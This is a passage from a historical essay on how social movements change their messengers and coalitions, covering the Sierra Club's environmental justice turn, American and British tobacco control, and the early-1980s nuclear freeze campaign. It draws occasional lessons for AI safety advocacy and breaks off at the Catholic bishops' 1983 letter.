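Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's executive director, first reacted to the letter with "irritation and resentment," he told High Country News. He had fasted with the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez and was already trying to persuade his board to fund communities fighting toxic dumps. One board member, trembling with anger, had told him he was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization." Fischer soon saw that the letter was useful to him, because outsiders were now demanding what he had failed to get through internal argument.

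In October 1991 he was one of the few white people among about 650 participants at the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington. He and John Adams, who ran the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), sat on stage through three hours of criticism and then had three minutes to answer. The delegates adopted 17 principles of environmental justice, which went well beyond waste sites to demand safe workplaces, affirm a right to political and economic self-determination, and oppose nuclear testing and military occupation. The seventh principle, the closest to SWOP's complaint, demands a right to take part "as equal partners at every level of decision-making," from assessing needs to enforcement.

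At the club's centennial in 1992, the year he left, Fischer went further than most of his colleagues. He called for a "friendly takeover" by people of color and said the struggle for environmental justice must be the club's primary goal in its second century.

The club made real but small changes. It hired its first environmental justice organizer in 1992, and by 2010 it had 12, mostly people of color, who worked at the request of local communities. Leslie Fields, who ran the program, counted among its victories the 2008 closing of a copper smelter that had released lead and arsenic into El Paso. According to High Country News, no other big environmental group had a substantial environmental justice staff. Fields's annual budget for pursuing Fischer's primary goal was about $1 million, or a little over 1% of the club's $87.4 million revenue in 2008.

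The other groups described their own records to High Country News for the letter's twentieth anniversary. NRDC had added environmental justice to its mission statement. Audubon had opened eight nature centers in urban communities. The National Parks Conservation Association had started a cultural diversity program in 1996 and ended it in 2003. Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund called the letter "galvanizing" but said the demand to stop operating ignored good relationships his staff already had. The retired president of Friends of the Earth said SWOP hadn't realized that his organization already emphasized social justice. Because these accounts come from the groups themselves, they are better evidence of what each group started than of whether people in the communities noticed.

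Some people objected to the whole direction, including Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar at the University of Utah. He argued that society already spends enormous sums on human problems and very little on wilderness, so money that the Sierra Club spends in cities is money that wild land in Utah does not get. This is a serious argument that specialists in any neglected cause will recognize, but it is weak in assuming that the budget is fixed. Fischer thought a club of white, middle-class backpackers would lose influence as the country changed, and would then protect less wilderness.

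### A federal order and its revocation

The movement's biggest gain in Washington was Executive Order 12898, which President Clinton signed in February 1994. This gain did not depend on the large groups opening their boards. The order directed every federal agency to identify and address the "disproportionately high and adverse" health and environmental effects of its work on minority and low-income populations. It also set up an interagency working group and called for better data and more public participation. Environmental justice thus became a routine part of highway plans, permits and impact studies.

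The order created no right that anyone could enforce in court, so its force depended on how much a given administration cared. A later president could also revoke it, and President Trump did so on January 21, 2025, in an executive order that dealt mostly with ending diversity, equity and inclusion programs. In March, the EPA announced that it would close its environmental justice offices.

The order was not a failure, since it lasted almost 31 years. But the Clean Air Act of 1970 is still law, and repealing it would take a vote of Congress. Lawmakers from both parties had supported that act. By 2025, however, environmental justice was closely tied to one party, and the administration associated it with diversity, equity and inclusion policies.

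### Who got the jobs

*The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations*, by the sociologist Dorceta Taylor (2014), was the most detailed diversity count up to then, covering 191 conservation and preservation groups. Ethnic minorities were about 38% of the US population, but they made up 12.0% of these groups' paid staff, 11.3% of people in leadership posts and 4.6% of board members. Of the 114 presidents whose race Taylor could identify, one was not white. Minorities were best represented in outward-facing jobs, holding about a third of the community organizer posts and seven of the 12 diversity manager posts.

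Fischer told the Los Angeles Times in 1990 that minorities rarely applied for professional jobs at the Sierra Club. Taylor heard a similar explanation from the groups in the 2014 study, but found that they filled many jobs by word of mouth and rarely recruited at minority-serving colleges. Minorities made up 12.8% of the groups' hires in the previous three years and 12.0% of their staff, so ordinary turnover would barely change the staff's makeup. Over a third of the groups had not worked with an ethnic minority organization during those three years, and 40% had not worked with a low-income one.

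Change then came faster. Green 2.0, the campaign that commissioned Taylor's report, now publishes a yearly count. For 2022, according to Nexus Media, people of color were 36.5% of full-time staff and 34% of senior staff, and led 31% of the groups. Part of the jump comes from comparing different organizations, because Taylor's 191 included many small conservation groups, while Green 2.0 mostly surveys well-known national groups that volunteer to take part. But sampling alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

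The rise has since stopped. Axios' *Anti-DEI efforts apparently hurting environmental sector* (2023) reported no growth in senior staff or board members of color between 2022 and 2023. A year later Green 2.0's *2024 Transparency Report* (2024) recorded the first decline at every level, by 3% on boards, 4% among heads of organizations and 9% among full-time staff. These seem to be percentage points, since the report describes the 4% drop among heads as two-thirds of an earlier 6% gain. Some shares were back near their 2020 level. The Climate Justice Alliance, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice were among the organizations that declined to take part, so the count leaves out some organizations that people of color already run.

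### Representation, consultation and shared control

Stover predicted in 1990 that the strains would disappear once the large groups put minorities on their boards. Guerrero's objection suggests that he was too optimistic, because a person can have a seat without having any power over the agenda. Three arrangements are easy to confuse here, and each would leave different evidence:

- Representation means that people from the new constituency hold jobs or board seats. It shows up in staff counts, especially in who holds the senior posts and who controls budgets.
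- Consultation means that a group asks outsiders before it decides but keeps the decision. Evidence would be meetings held before the group took a position, and some positions that changed afterward.
- Shared control means that outsiders can set priorities, direct money or block a decision. The best evidence would be a case in which a large group gave up something its own members wanted because its partners refused.

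By these standards, the large groups made considerable progress on representation, at least until 2023, and they also consulted more. Shared control is much harder to find. The Sierra Club's rule of working at a community's request comes closest, since local people start the project. But the rule covered a program with about 1% of the club's money, and it gave outsiders no vote on the rest. Fischer's friendly takeover would have meant actually sharing control.

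Groups that share control with a new constituency have to decide who speaks for it. In September 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted unanimously for a symbolic ban on the Sierra Club, NRDC and two other groups, because they had helped shut down a power station that bought Hopi coal. The president of the Navajo Nation supported the council. But many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo. A conservation group that promised to follow "the community" would have had to choose between the elected government and the activists, and making that choice would have left it with a good deal of power.

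AI safety organizations could easily make the same substitutions, hiring a former union official to run outreach (representation) or showing unions a draft bill (consultation) instead of sharing control. Unions share control of a coalition only if they can help decide which bills it backs, even when they would trade a rule on catastrophic risk for one on layoffs. An organization that would never accept that trade should say so early, because SWOP's anger came largely from people claiming to speak for communities they did not answer to.

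### The Sierra Club's decline

The opposite complaint is that a movement can take on so many causes that it loses the people it had. *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, by Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) in the New York Times, made this case. During Trump's first term, when donations were pouring in, the club's leaders took up racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigrant rights. By 2025, they found, the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. Its recorded federal political donations fell from $3.6 million in the 2020 campaign to none in 2024. In 2025, the board fired its executive director, Ben Jealous, a former president of the NAACP, in the same year that the second Trump administration was canceling wind farms and loosening pollution limits.

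Some of the critics were the Sierra Club's natural allies. A group of its managers wrote in June 2025 that the club was "in a downward spiral." Legal Planet's *What the hell happened to the Sierra Club* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog, accused the leaders of injuring the club, possibly fatally. Deseret News (2025) quoted a Wisconsin hunter who felt that the club had driven him away over his social views. Hunters and anglers were once the largest part of the conservation movement, so the club was losing the kind of member who had made the movement politically mixed.

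In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, the club's new director, Loren Blackford (2025), called the article a "hit piece" and disputed its numbers. She counted 3.38 million members and supporters, including active email lists, and said the club had changed how it counts. She said it raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017, and that a capital campaign had made 2019 an unusually high baseline. She also said the club spent $1.5 million on politics in the 2024 cycle and never had 108 employees working only on equity. More basically, she argued that environmental wins will stay limited if only a narrow group cares about them.

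Her reply helps on some points. If the definition of a supporter changed, outsiders cannot tell whether the true loss is closer to 60% or to the 15% her total implies. The 2019 baseline does exaggerate the fall in income. But a 2017 baseline understates it, because consumer prices rose by more than a quarter between then and 2024. Even without adjusting for inflation, $1.5 million is less than half of $3.6 million. The club also remains active. Newsroom America's *Sierra Club Touts 2026 Advocacy Wins, Legal Fights Against Trump Administration* (2026) repeats its claims of 703,830 participants in its actions during 2026 and nearly 200 legal filings. The article gives a membership figure for Florida but none for the country.

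It is unclear whether the wider agenda caused the decline. Environmental groups tend to attract donors when a hostile president takes office and lose them when he leaves, so some fall after 2020 was likely whatever the club did. The club also went through a change of leadership that went badly and a public reassessment of its founder, John Muir. Blackford described the recent past as "difficult years" and listed repairs to how the club handles complaints against staff and volunteers, including making sure people know what they are accused of. A bad disciplinary process can damage morale whatever an organization's agenda. Comparing the club with NRDC, which also wrote environmental justice into its mission, would help separate these causes, as would surveying lapsed members about why they left.

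Even if the agenda was to blame, the case is weaker evidence about SWOP's demands than it might seem. According to the reporting, the club's leaders chose to adopt new causes. That is different from giving a neighborhood group a vote on a campaign against the local smelter, and probably drives away different people. Someone who disagrees with the club about immigration can still work with immigrants to close a smelter, but may well stop paying dues to an organization that takes a side on immigration in their name.

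## Changing who speaks: tobacco control from moral reform to medicine

Around 1900, the best-known campaigners against cigarettes were Protestant temperance workers, and by the 1960s they were cancer researchers and government doctors. The arguments changed much less. The historian Cassandra Tate notes in *Antismoking Movement Before 1950* that the early reformers already believed that cigarettes were addictive, that smoke harmed people nearby, and that parents' smoking harmed their children. So these arguments alone can't explain why the first movement collapsed and the second lasted.

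### Lucy Page Gaston's crusade

In the 1880s most Americans who used tobacco chewed it or smoked pipes and cigars. Cigarettes were new, and immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were the first large group to smoke them. Middle-class reformers distrusted these immigrants' habits. In 1892 the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which campaigned against alcohol, petitioned the Senate about cigarettes. A committee agreed that cigarettes endangered public health but told the petitioners to take the matter to the states.

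Lucy Page Gaston, an Illinois schoolteacher turned journalist, founded the Anti-Cigarette League in 1899 and ran it from the Chicago building that housed the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, according to Chicago magazine. Within two years the League claimed 300,000 members, mostly schoolchildren. Its main charge was that a boy who smoked would go on to drink, take drugs, gamble and commit crimes. Some supporters also called tobacco a "race poison" that would weaken white Protestants. Gaston spoke at a eugenics conference in 1914, but *When and Why the Anti-Smoking Movement Began* (Alan Blum, Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, 2024) found too little evidence that eugenics drove the campaign.

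The moral case did well in state legislatures, fifteen of which banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes between 1893 and 1921. The bans were harder to enforce. According to the Kansas Historical Society, merchants in Kansas ignored the ban and charged high prices. Utah hardly enforced its law until early 1923, when police arrested four prominent businessmen. *The Cigarette Ban of the 1920s Caused an Uproar* (Reeve, 1995) describes the crowd that packed a Salt Lake City theater to condemn the law. The state repealed it that year.

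By then the movement had lost most of its allies because of the First World War. The army issued cigarettes to soldiers, and the YMCA and the Salvation Army, which had both disapproved of them, helped hand them out because smoking seemed better than liquor and prostitutes. Gaston told the secretary of war that it was folly to "dope up" the troops, and in 1918 she lost the leadership of her own league. After national Prohibition, states that could no longer tax alcohol wanted to tax cigarettes instead. Kansas repealed the last ban in 1927. Gaston had argued largely that cigarettes led to drink, so once they looked like a substitute for drink, temperance supporters had much less reason to oppose them.

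### Doctors take over the warning

Lung cancer among British men over 45 increased sixfold between 1930 and 1945. To find out why, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked lung cancer patients and comparison groups about their past smoking. In 1950 they reported a "real association" between smoking and the disease. Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham reached similar conclusions in the United States. Patients may misremember their habits, so researchers also followed people forward in time. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society tracked 187,766 men with the help of the society's volunteers, who did the fieldwork, and their results strengthened the case against cigarettes.

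At first the medical profession did not want to advise the public. In 1956, a gastroenterologist asked Britain's Royal College of Physicians for a statement on smoking (Berridge, 2007, *Medicine and the Public*). The president refused because he doubted that advising the public was the College's function. The next president, Robert Platt, set up a committee, which decided to write for the public and to leave air pollution for a separate report. People could avoid smoking but not dirty air, and the committee thought discussing pollution might distract from smoking.

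The College hired a public relations consultant and held its first press conference for the report in March 1962. When a reporter said that a heavy smoker's risk of lung cancer was only one in 23, Platt asked if he would fly with an airline that crashed one plane in 23. By autumn 1963 the report had sold more than 33,000 copies in Britain and 50,000 in the United States.

The US Surgeon General's advisory committee also reviewed existing studies rather than running new ones. Its January 1964 report concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and that the average male smoker had nine to ten times the risk of a nonsmoker. Nathanson (1999), in *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, argues that the committee's contribution was to give scattered findings authority by making them the federal government's official view.

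Doctors also followed their own advice. Smith (2008), in *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, collected 57 studies and found that smoking among physicians fell from around 40% in the 1960s to less than 10% by the 1980s. Only some of the surveys counted pipes and cigars, many gave no response rate, and one from 1982 still found 15% of male and 21% of female physicians smoking. The decline is still clear, and it presumably made doctors more convincing messengers.

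Doctors' largest organization, the American Medical Association (AMA), was less brave. In 1965 it refused to endorse the Surgeon General's report because it was trying to defeat Medicare, the proposed health insurance program for older people, and did not want to annoy lawmakers from tobacco states.

### Why the reports changed so little

The share of Americans who agreed that smoking caused lung cancer rose from 41% in 1954 to 70% by 1970, but policy changed much less. The Federal Trade Commission wanted warnings on packs and in advertisements. Congress instead required a mild caution in small print on the pack, barred states from demanding more, and suspended for three years the commission's power to require warnings in advertisements. Bailey (2004), in *From "Informed Choice" to "Social Hygiene"*, points out that the industry's allies then chaired a third of House committees and a quarter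 of Senate ones, and that tobacco supported about two million jobs. In Britain, where tobacco taxes mattered a great deal to the Treasury, the minister in charge assured manufacturers that the government did not want a "catastrophic change in smoking habits."

Industry power explains much of this, but the doctors' framing also made it easy for governments to do little. If smokers harm only themselves, and a label has told them so, it is hard to say what else the government should do. The American Cancer Society told Congress in 1964 that it opposed any law prohibiting smoking and would rely on persuasion. The society also had selfish reasons for caution. Its divisions in tobacco states had warned that they would not be able to raise money, so it attacked cigarettes but did not attack the companies until the 1980s.

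Antismoking information seems to have done more when people saw it repeatedly than when they were told once. In 1967 the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded federal regulators to make broadcasters who ran cigarette commercials also carry antismoking messages, about one for every three commercials. Annual consumption fell from 4,280 cigarettes per person in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970. The industry then accepted a ban on broadcast advertising, which also ended the free antismoking messages, and consumption rose again until 1973. Other changes in those years may also have affected consumption.

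### The person at the next table

In early 1971 Clara Gouin, whose father had died of lung cancer at 57, invited friends from her Maryland neighborhood and church to her living room, where they founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP). The local lung association lent them space, a mimeograph machine and its mailing list. By 1974 GASP had 56 chapters in the United States, although Gouin's yearly budget never exceeded $10,000. GASP asked nonsmokers to defend their right to clean air. This avoided the difficulty with informed choice, because nonsmokers had not chosen to breathe other people's smoke, and even a libertarian can accept a law that prevents harm to others.

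GASP campaigned against secondhand smoke before scientists had established how harmful it was. The Surgeon General's 1972 report warned only that smoke in a closed room or car might build up dangerous levels of carbon monoxide, and the Surgeon General did not conclude that other people's smoke caused lung cancer until 1986. Yet 46% of Americans already thought smoke was hazardous to nonsmokers in 1974, and 81% did in 1987. Nathanson explains that people demand much less proof of a risk when somebody else imposes it on them, and they already knew that smoke was killing smokers. AI safety advocates can also argue that the risk is imposed on people, but they have no comparable death toll to cite.

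GASP's approach could have backfired if later research had contradicted its claims. Overreach did harm even when the evidence was good. In 1998 a federal judge annulled large parts of an Environmental Protection Agency report on secondhand smoke, partly because the agency had drawn its conclusions before finishing a sound risk assessment.

Most of the victories were local. Californian activists narrowly lost statewide votes in 1978 and 1980 and turned to cities, where the industry's money and lobbyists had less influence. By 1993 more than 500 communities restricted smoking. Activists later changed their argument, as the public health researcher Michael Siegel recalls in Talking Points Memo's *What Would It Take For Guns To One Day Go The Way Of Cigarettes?*. The industry kept replying that customers who disliked smoke could eat elsewhere, so activists began to talk about waiters and bartenders,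 who had to be there to earn a living. This did not win over the unions. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, opposed a federal rule on workplace smoke because, its safety director explained, many members smoked and didn't think it was the government's business.

### Children and the "paediatric disease"

In 1962 a British civil servant predicted that governments could build on parents' concern for their children, and some of the women at Gouin's first meeting were mothers of young children. But children became the center of the American campaign only in the 1990s. R. J. Reynolds had introduced the cartoon character Joe Camel in 1988, and the share of high school seniors who smoked rose from 17% in 1992 to nearly 25% a few years later. David Kessler, who headed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called smoking a "paediatric disease." In 1996 the FDA issued rules against outdoor advertising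 near schools, branded T-shirts and cigarette companies' sponsorship of sporting events. According to PBS, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids started that year with money from the American Cancer Society, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and others.

Focusing on children was politically convenient, since hardly anybody will argue that a 14-year-old has made an informed choice. It also weakened the industry's defense of adult smoking, because most adult smokers had started as teenagers and become addicted. But it implied that marketing to adults was acceptable. When President Clinton announced the rules, he said that companies still had a right to market cigarettes to adults, and some tobacco control advocates disliked the focus on children. Nor did this focus give the FDA legal authority over tobacco. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no such authority, and it did not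 get it until 2009.

### Why tobacco did better than guns

Nathanson tried to explain tobacco control's success by comparing it with gun control. Cigarettes and guns were both common, films romanticized both, and both movements took shape around 1970 against rich and well-connected opponents. She used interviews with activists, observation, archives and published accounts, and compared deaths, behavior, public attitudes and laws up to the mid-1990s. Smoking had fallen and become much less acceptable, while personal gun ownership had barely changed and about four in ten Americans thought a gun made a home safer.

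She concluded that movements of this kind succeed under three conditions:

1. The threat is credible to the public as well as to scientists. Researchers largely agreed about smoking, and GASP could present clean air as a right. Researchers disagreed about guns, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) had already claimed the language of rights.
2. The movement can mobilize a diverse set of organizations. The Cancer Society was respectable and cautious, while GASP was neither, and the two were useful to each other. Some gun control groups would not even share mailing lists.
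3. Political openings arrive when the opponent is weak. Tobacco lost many friendly committee chairs as the South began electing Republicans to a Congress that Democrats controlled, and documents that came out in 1994 proved that the companies had known about disease and addiction for decades. The NRA had a large and loyal membership, whereas smokers' rights groups were mostly fronts for the industry.

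Two cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, since tobacco control met all three and gun control met few. Nathanson also concedes that people tend to judge an opponent's vulnerability by whether it lost, which makes the third condition a bit circular. The first condition has the best support, because she can point to the order of events. The public accepted the danger of secondhand smoke long before the research was strong, but ignored nicotine addiction for years after researchers had established it.

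Her case study of gun control also suggests that a movement's best new messenger need not be a doctor. Activists gave police organizations much of the credit for passing the Brady bill, the 1993 federal handgun law. One activist said that he and his colleagues were "just liberal preachers," but that people started caring when a local officer raised the subject.

### Who could bargain with the industry

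By the mid-1990s the movement included medical associations, local activists, children's advocates and trial lawyers. States began to join in 1994, when Mississippi sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and 40 other states had followed by the end of 1997. In April 1997 the public learned that several attorneys general were holding secret talks with the industry about a national settlement, and that Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids was advising them.

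PBS reports that the White House insisted that Myers, an experienced lawyer and respected advocate, take part in the talks, but the groups whose cause he was there to protect had not chosen him. Novelli and Myers (1997), in *Statement*, explained that the aim was to make sure the public health community's views were heard. In May the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the AMA joined Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Statement About Tobacco Settlement Discussions* (1997), defending the decision to stay in the talks and promising not to seek "an agreement at any cost." The Multinational Monitor reports that colleagues had begged Myers and the AMA's former president to keep out. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) report that most of the tobacco control community thought it was simply wrong for its organizations to negotiate in secret with the industry.

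The agreement of June 20, 1997, which needed an act of Congress, offered money and substantial public health measures. In exchange, according to the chair of a U.S. House hearing, the companies would escape class actions and punitive damages for past misconduct, and their yearly damages would be capped. Supporters pointed out that the industry had lost only one case in almost 40 years, so the right to sue was worth little in practice. Opponents thought the lawsuits were finally starting to work, and local activists expected Congress to add loopholes and override stronger state and city laws.

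Two coalitions formed. ENACT, which Myers's organization set up, included most of the big national health charities and medical associations. It was willing to consider some legal protection for tobacco companies, depending on what else a bill contained. Save Lives, Not Tobacco had more than 350 member organizations, mostly state and local, and ruled out any such protection. The American Lung Association, whose local branches had helped GASP, was the only large national health organization that firmly opposed legal protection.

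Attempts to reunite them caused some embarrassment. In February 1998 Kessler and the former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop held a press conference at which twenty health groups opposed immunity for the industry, and California Healthline's *SETTLEMENT* relayed press reports that the rift had been patched up. But according to Bloch and colleagues, five ENACT members surprised Koop and Kessler with a letter that accepted legislation addressing liability "in some limited way." A memo in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council described the ENACT groups as generally more moderate than Koop and Kessler.

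The main bill died in the Senate in June 1998, after the industry had spent $40 million on advertisements against it. Bloch and colleagues think the two coalitions wasted time fighting each other. That is probably true, though the industry's campaign and the senators from tobacco states might have defeated the bill anyway. In November, 46 states settled with the companies without Congress. Together with four earlier state settlements, this agreement brought more than $200 billion over 25 years, along with limits on advertising. The movement, which had argued for a year and a half about who could speak for it, was not a direct party to the final agreement.

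Each side was partly right. Opponents had said the states could get money and advertising limits without giving the industry the sweeping immunity in the 1997 deal, and the states did. But FDA authority, which the failed bill included, took another eleven years.

An AI safety organization could face the same dispute if it negotiated with AI companies over a bill that required testing but protected the companies from lawsuits. The organization might consider the lawsuits minor, but parents who had joined the coalition because they were suing one of the companies would not.

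### How much credit the movement deserves

The share of American adults who smoke fell by about 70%, from 42.4% in 1965 to 12.5% in 2020, according to Talking Points Memo. Few health campaigns have coincided with such a large change in an addictive habit, although cigarettes still kill more than 480,000 Americans a year.

The grassroots movement cannot have started the decline, because cigarette consumption fell in 1964 and again in the late 1960s, before GASP existed. In a 1981 paper, the economist Kenneth Warner tried to isolate the movement's effect during the 1970s. According to Nathanson, Warner allowed for news coverage and taxes and concluded that falling consumption and the new smoking laws probably both reflected a "nonsmoking ethos" for which the movement was responsible. This is suggestive, but a drop that news and taxes don't explain could have other causes, such as smokers watching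 friends die.

Price also mattered. Bailey cites estimates that a 10% price increase cuts consumption by 3–5%. The movement deserves some credit for higher prices, since antismoking campaigners pressed for higher taxes and voters in several states approved them. France passed laws on tobacco advertising and public smoking in 1976 and 1990, but its smoking culture changed little, which suggests that laws need some support from social norms. The movement probably sped up the decline in smoking and clearly helped to win the local smoking laws, but nobody can say how much of the 30-percentage-point drop it caused.

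The benefits were also very uneven. In 1994, Americans who had not finished high school smoked at about the same rate as highly educated Americans had in 1966. Nathanson found that richer California counties adopted smoking restrictions earlier, and she inferred that the activists were wealthier and better educated than average. The activists had the most success with people of similar wealth and education.

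### Moral judgment in medical language

Moral arguments against smoking continued alongside the medical ones. From the beginning, GASP wanted to make smoking so unpopular that smokers would quit, and Nathanson calls the nonsmokers' rights movement a moral crusade in many respects. Bailey argues that campaigners moved from informed choice to "social hygiene," treating smoking like an infectious disease that the government had to control. Some described smoking around children as child abuse. The share of Americans who said they lacked sympathy for smokers rose from 32% in 1994 to 38% in 2001.

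Libertarian critics also thought Gaston's program had returned. The Cato Institute's *RESPONSE TO SUPPLEMENTARY QUESTIONS ON THE GLOBAL TOBACCO SETTLEMENT* described what Koop and Kessler wanted as "just Prohibition, without the label." This was an exaggeration, since Gaston's laws stopped adults from buying cigarettes and the later ones mostly restricted where they could smoke. The grounds for disapproval had also changed. Gaston objected to what smoking did to a boy's character, which nobody could measure, whereas the later campaigners made claims about harm to other people's lungs that research could have disproved.

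Even so, disapproval became harder to defend as smoking became concentrated among people with less money and education than the campaigners. In *Social movements and human rights rhetoric in tobacco control*, Jacobson and Banerjee feared the movement might lose ground and advised it to emphasize voluntary non-smoking and human rights.

Advocates could also blame the tobacco companies instead of the smokers, and by 1988 a Cancer Society official felt free to call the companies "merchants of death" on television. Nathanson worried that attacking them was becoming a goal in itself. She argued that smoking had declined because it became socially unacceptable, and that attacks on greedy corporations might be satisfying without getting anyone to quit. Her explanation of the earlier decline has merit, but pressure on the companies also produced the advertising limits of 1998.

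## Uniting allies behind one demand: the nuclear freeze campaign

In the early 1980s, opponents of nuclear weapons asked their allies to support a freeze, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This demand was much shorter than the settlement that divided the tobacco control groups, which had dozens of clauses. Within three years, roughly seven in ten Americans, most of the large churches and a majority of the House of Representatives supported the freeze. Two years after that, the campaign was shrinking fast, and neither country had frozen its arsenal.

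### Pacifists, communists and the older peace movement

Public alarm about nuclear weapons first rose after Hiroshima. It lasted only a few years, until fear of the Soviet Union outweighed fear of the bomb, as the sociologist David Meyer writes in *How to Save the World*. Later waves of protest faded too. Between waves, pacifist groups such as the Fellowship of Reconciliation and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, did much of the work against nuclear weapons. They opposed war in general, so people who thought the country needed a strong deterrent had little reason to take their advice about which weapons to build.

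The suspicion of communist sympathy had some basis. In 1950 a Soviet-backed peace organization collected signatures around the world for a ban on atomic weapons, when the Soviet Union had far fewer of them than the United States. Ten years later a senator accused communists of infiltrating the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the best-known American group against nuclear testing. SANE responded by barring communists and lost many members.

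In 1979 the main peace groups were asking for a moratorium on new nuclear weapons that would apply to the United States but not the Soviet Union. Whatever their motives, this demand reinforced what their critics already believed.

### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, became an editor there, and then studied arms control at MIT. In mid-1979 she urged peace groups to unite behind two goals, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad, according to historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. By December she had dropped the second goal. She told a meeting of antinuclear activists that if they made their proposed moratorium apply to both the United States and the Soviet Union, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you."

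In April 1980 her own institute and three peace groups published the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a hostile analysis, reprints the central demand, "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons." The halt would also apply to missiles and to any new planes built mainly to carry such weapons. Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people." The main words each dealt with a particular difficulty:

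- *Mutual* dealt with the charge of disloyalty, since the United States would stop only if the Soviet Union did. Governments had usually beaten antinuclear campaigns by replacing fear of nuclear war with fear of a nuclear-armed enemy, Meyer writes, and that was harder to do against a bilateral demand.
- *Freeze* meant that each side kept what it had. People who believed in deterrence could sign, provided they thought the two arsenals were roughly equal. (The Soviets had more and larger land-based missiles, while the Americans had more warheads.)
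- *Testing, production and deployment* covered everything at once. Earlier agreements had limited some weapons while both countries went on improving others. Forsberg, in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, also argued that the freeze had to be complete to make it easier to verify.
- *Verifiable* was for people who expected the Soviets to cheat. It was also the shakiest part. Satellites could watch a great deal, but The Texas Observer (1982) reported that experts disagreed on several points, including whether anyone could check a halt to making warheads.

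The United States had proposed a partial freeze in 1964, and Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had suggested another in 1979. Forsberg's contribution was a version that pacifists and supporters of deterrence could both sign.

### Town meetings, doctors and a million people in New York

Forsberg planned to win over the peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the general public, before taking the freeze into elections. Activists in western Massachusetts did not wait and, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, an account based on White House files, it also passed in 30 of the 33 communities that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day.

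The freeze campaign kept its founders. Pacifists led the first national conference, in March 1981, and the first coordinator, Randall Kehler, had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft. But Kehler was clean-cut and good at building consensus, and the organizers turned down office space from East Coast peace groups to set up their headquarters in St. Louis. The campaign did roughly the reverse of the tobacco campaign, which had changed its messengers much more than its arguments.

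Other groups supplied the new messengers. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which the Australian pediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped revive, warned about the medical effects of nuclear war. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear weapons for three presidents, organized a week of talks, films and vigils in 650 communities in April 1982. The freeze itself spread mostly through local votes. That March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for it. On June 12 nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest American political demonstration up to then.

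Wisconsin voted for the freeze in September 1982. Nine other states voted on it in November, and only Arizona rejected it. The campaign also won all but three of the local votes held in the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. The measures were advisory, since states do not run foreign policy, but about a third of the electorate had the chance to vote on them, more American voters than for any single question before.

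By late 1983, the freeze's endorsers included 25 national unions, more than 370 city councils, the American Nurses Association, the National Council of La Raza and the US Conference of Mayors. Many of these organizations had never taken a position on defense before. The AFL-CIO had declined to back the California measure in 1982 because it wanted the Senate to first ratify SALT II, an existing arms treaty, but it endorsed the freeze a year later.

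Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a freeze, with 20% opposed. This support was probably weaker than it looked. In a Newsweek poll from March 1982, 60% favored a freeze, but 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. In California, where the White House and its allies campaigned hard against it, the freeze measure passed by only 52% to 48%. The California campaign also divided its supporters. Harold Willens, the businessman who financed it, made the decisions in Los Angeles and spent about $2 million on advertising. Activists complained that the advertising left no local networks that could quickly produce a hundred letters to a congressman.

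### "Foreign agents"

In October 1982 Reagan told a gathering of veterans that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. In November he said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate it. Asked for evidence, he cited two articles in Reader's Digest and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that, according to the FBI and the CIA, there was no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. The following March, a declassified FBI report supported the chairman. Reagan kept insisting that a communist-dominated body had started the campaign.

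The leaders of the freeze were outraged, and kept lobbying Congress. Their defense could be simple, because their proposal would have bound Moscow too, and they had delivered their petitions, with 2.3 million signatures, to both the Soviet and American missions to the United Nations. It also helped that the rebuttal came from a congressman and the FBI. It did not help their case that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, called for a freeze of his own in May 1982, and that the Soviet press praised the American campaigners.

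The charge does not seem to have reduced public support for the freeze much, since the polls barely moved between 1982 and 1983. Advocates of slower AI development face a similar accusation, that they would hand the lead to China. They could probably answer it better by demanding limits that bind both the United States and China than by insisting that they are patriotic.

### The bishops' letter

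Catholic bishops were especially hard to dismiss as Soviet dupes. As a group they had been "almost jingoist" in the past, according to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*. On May 3, 1983, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops voted 238 to 9 for *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on war and peace.

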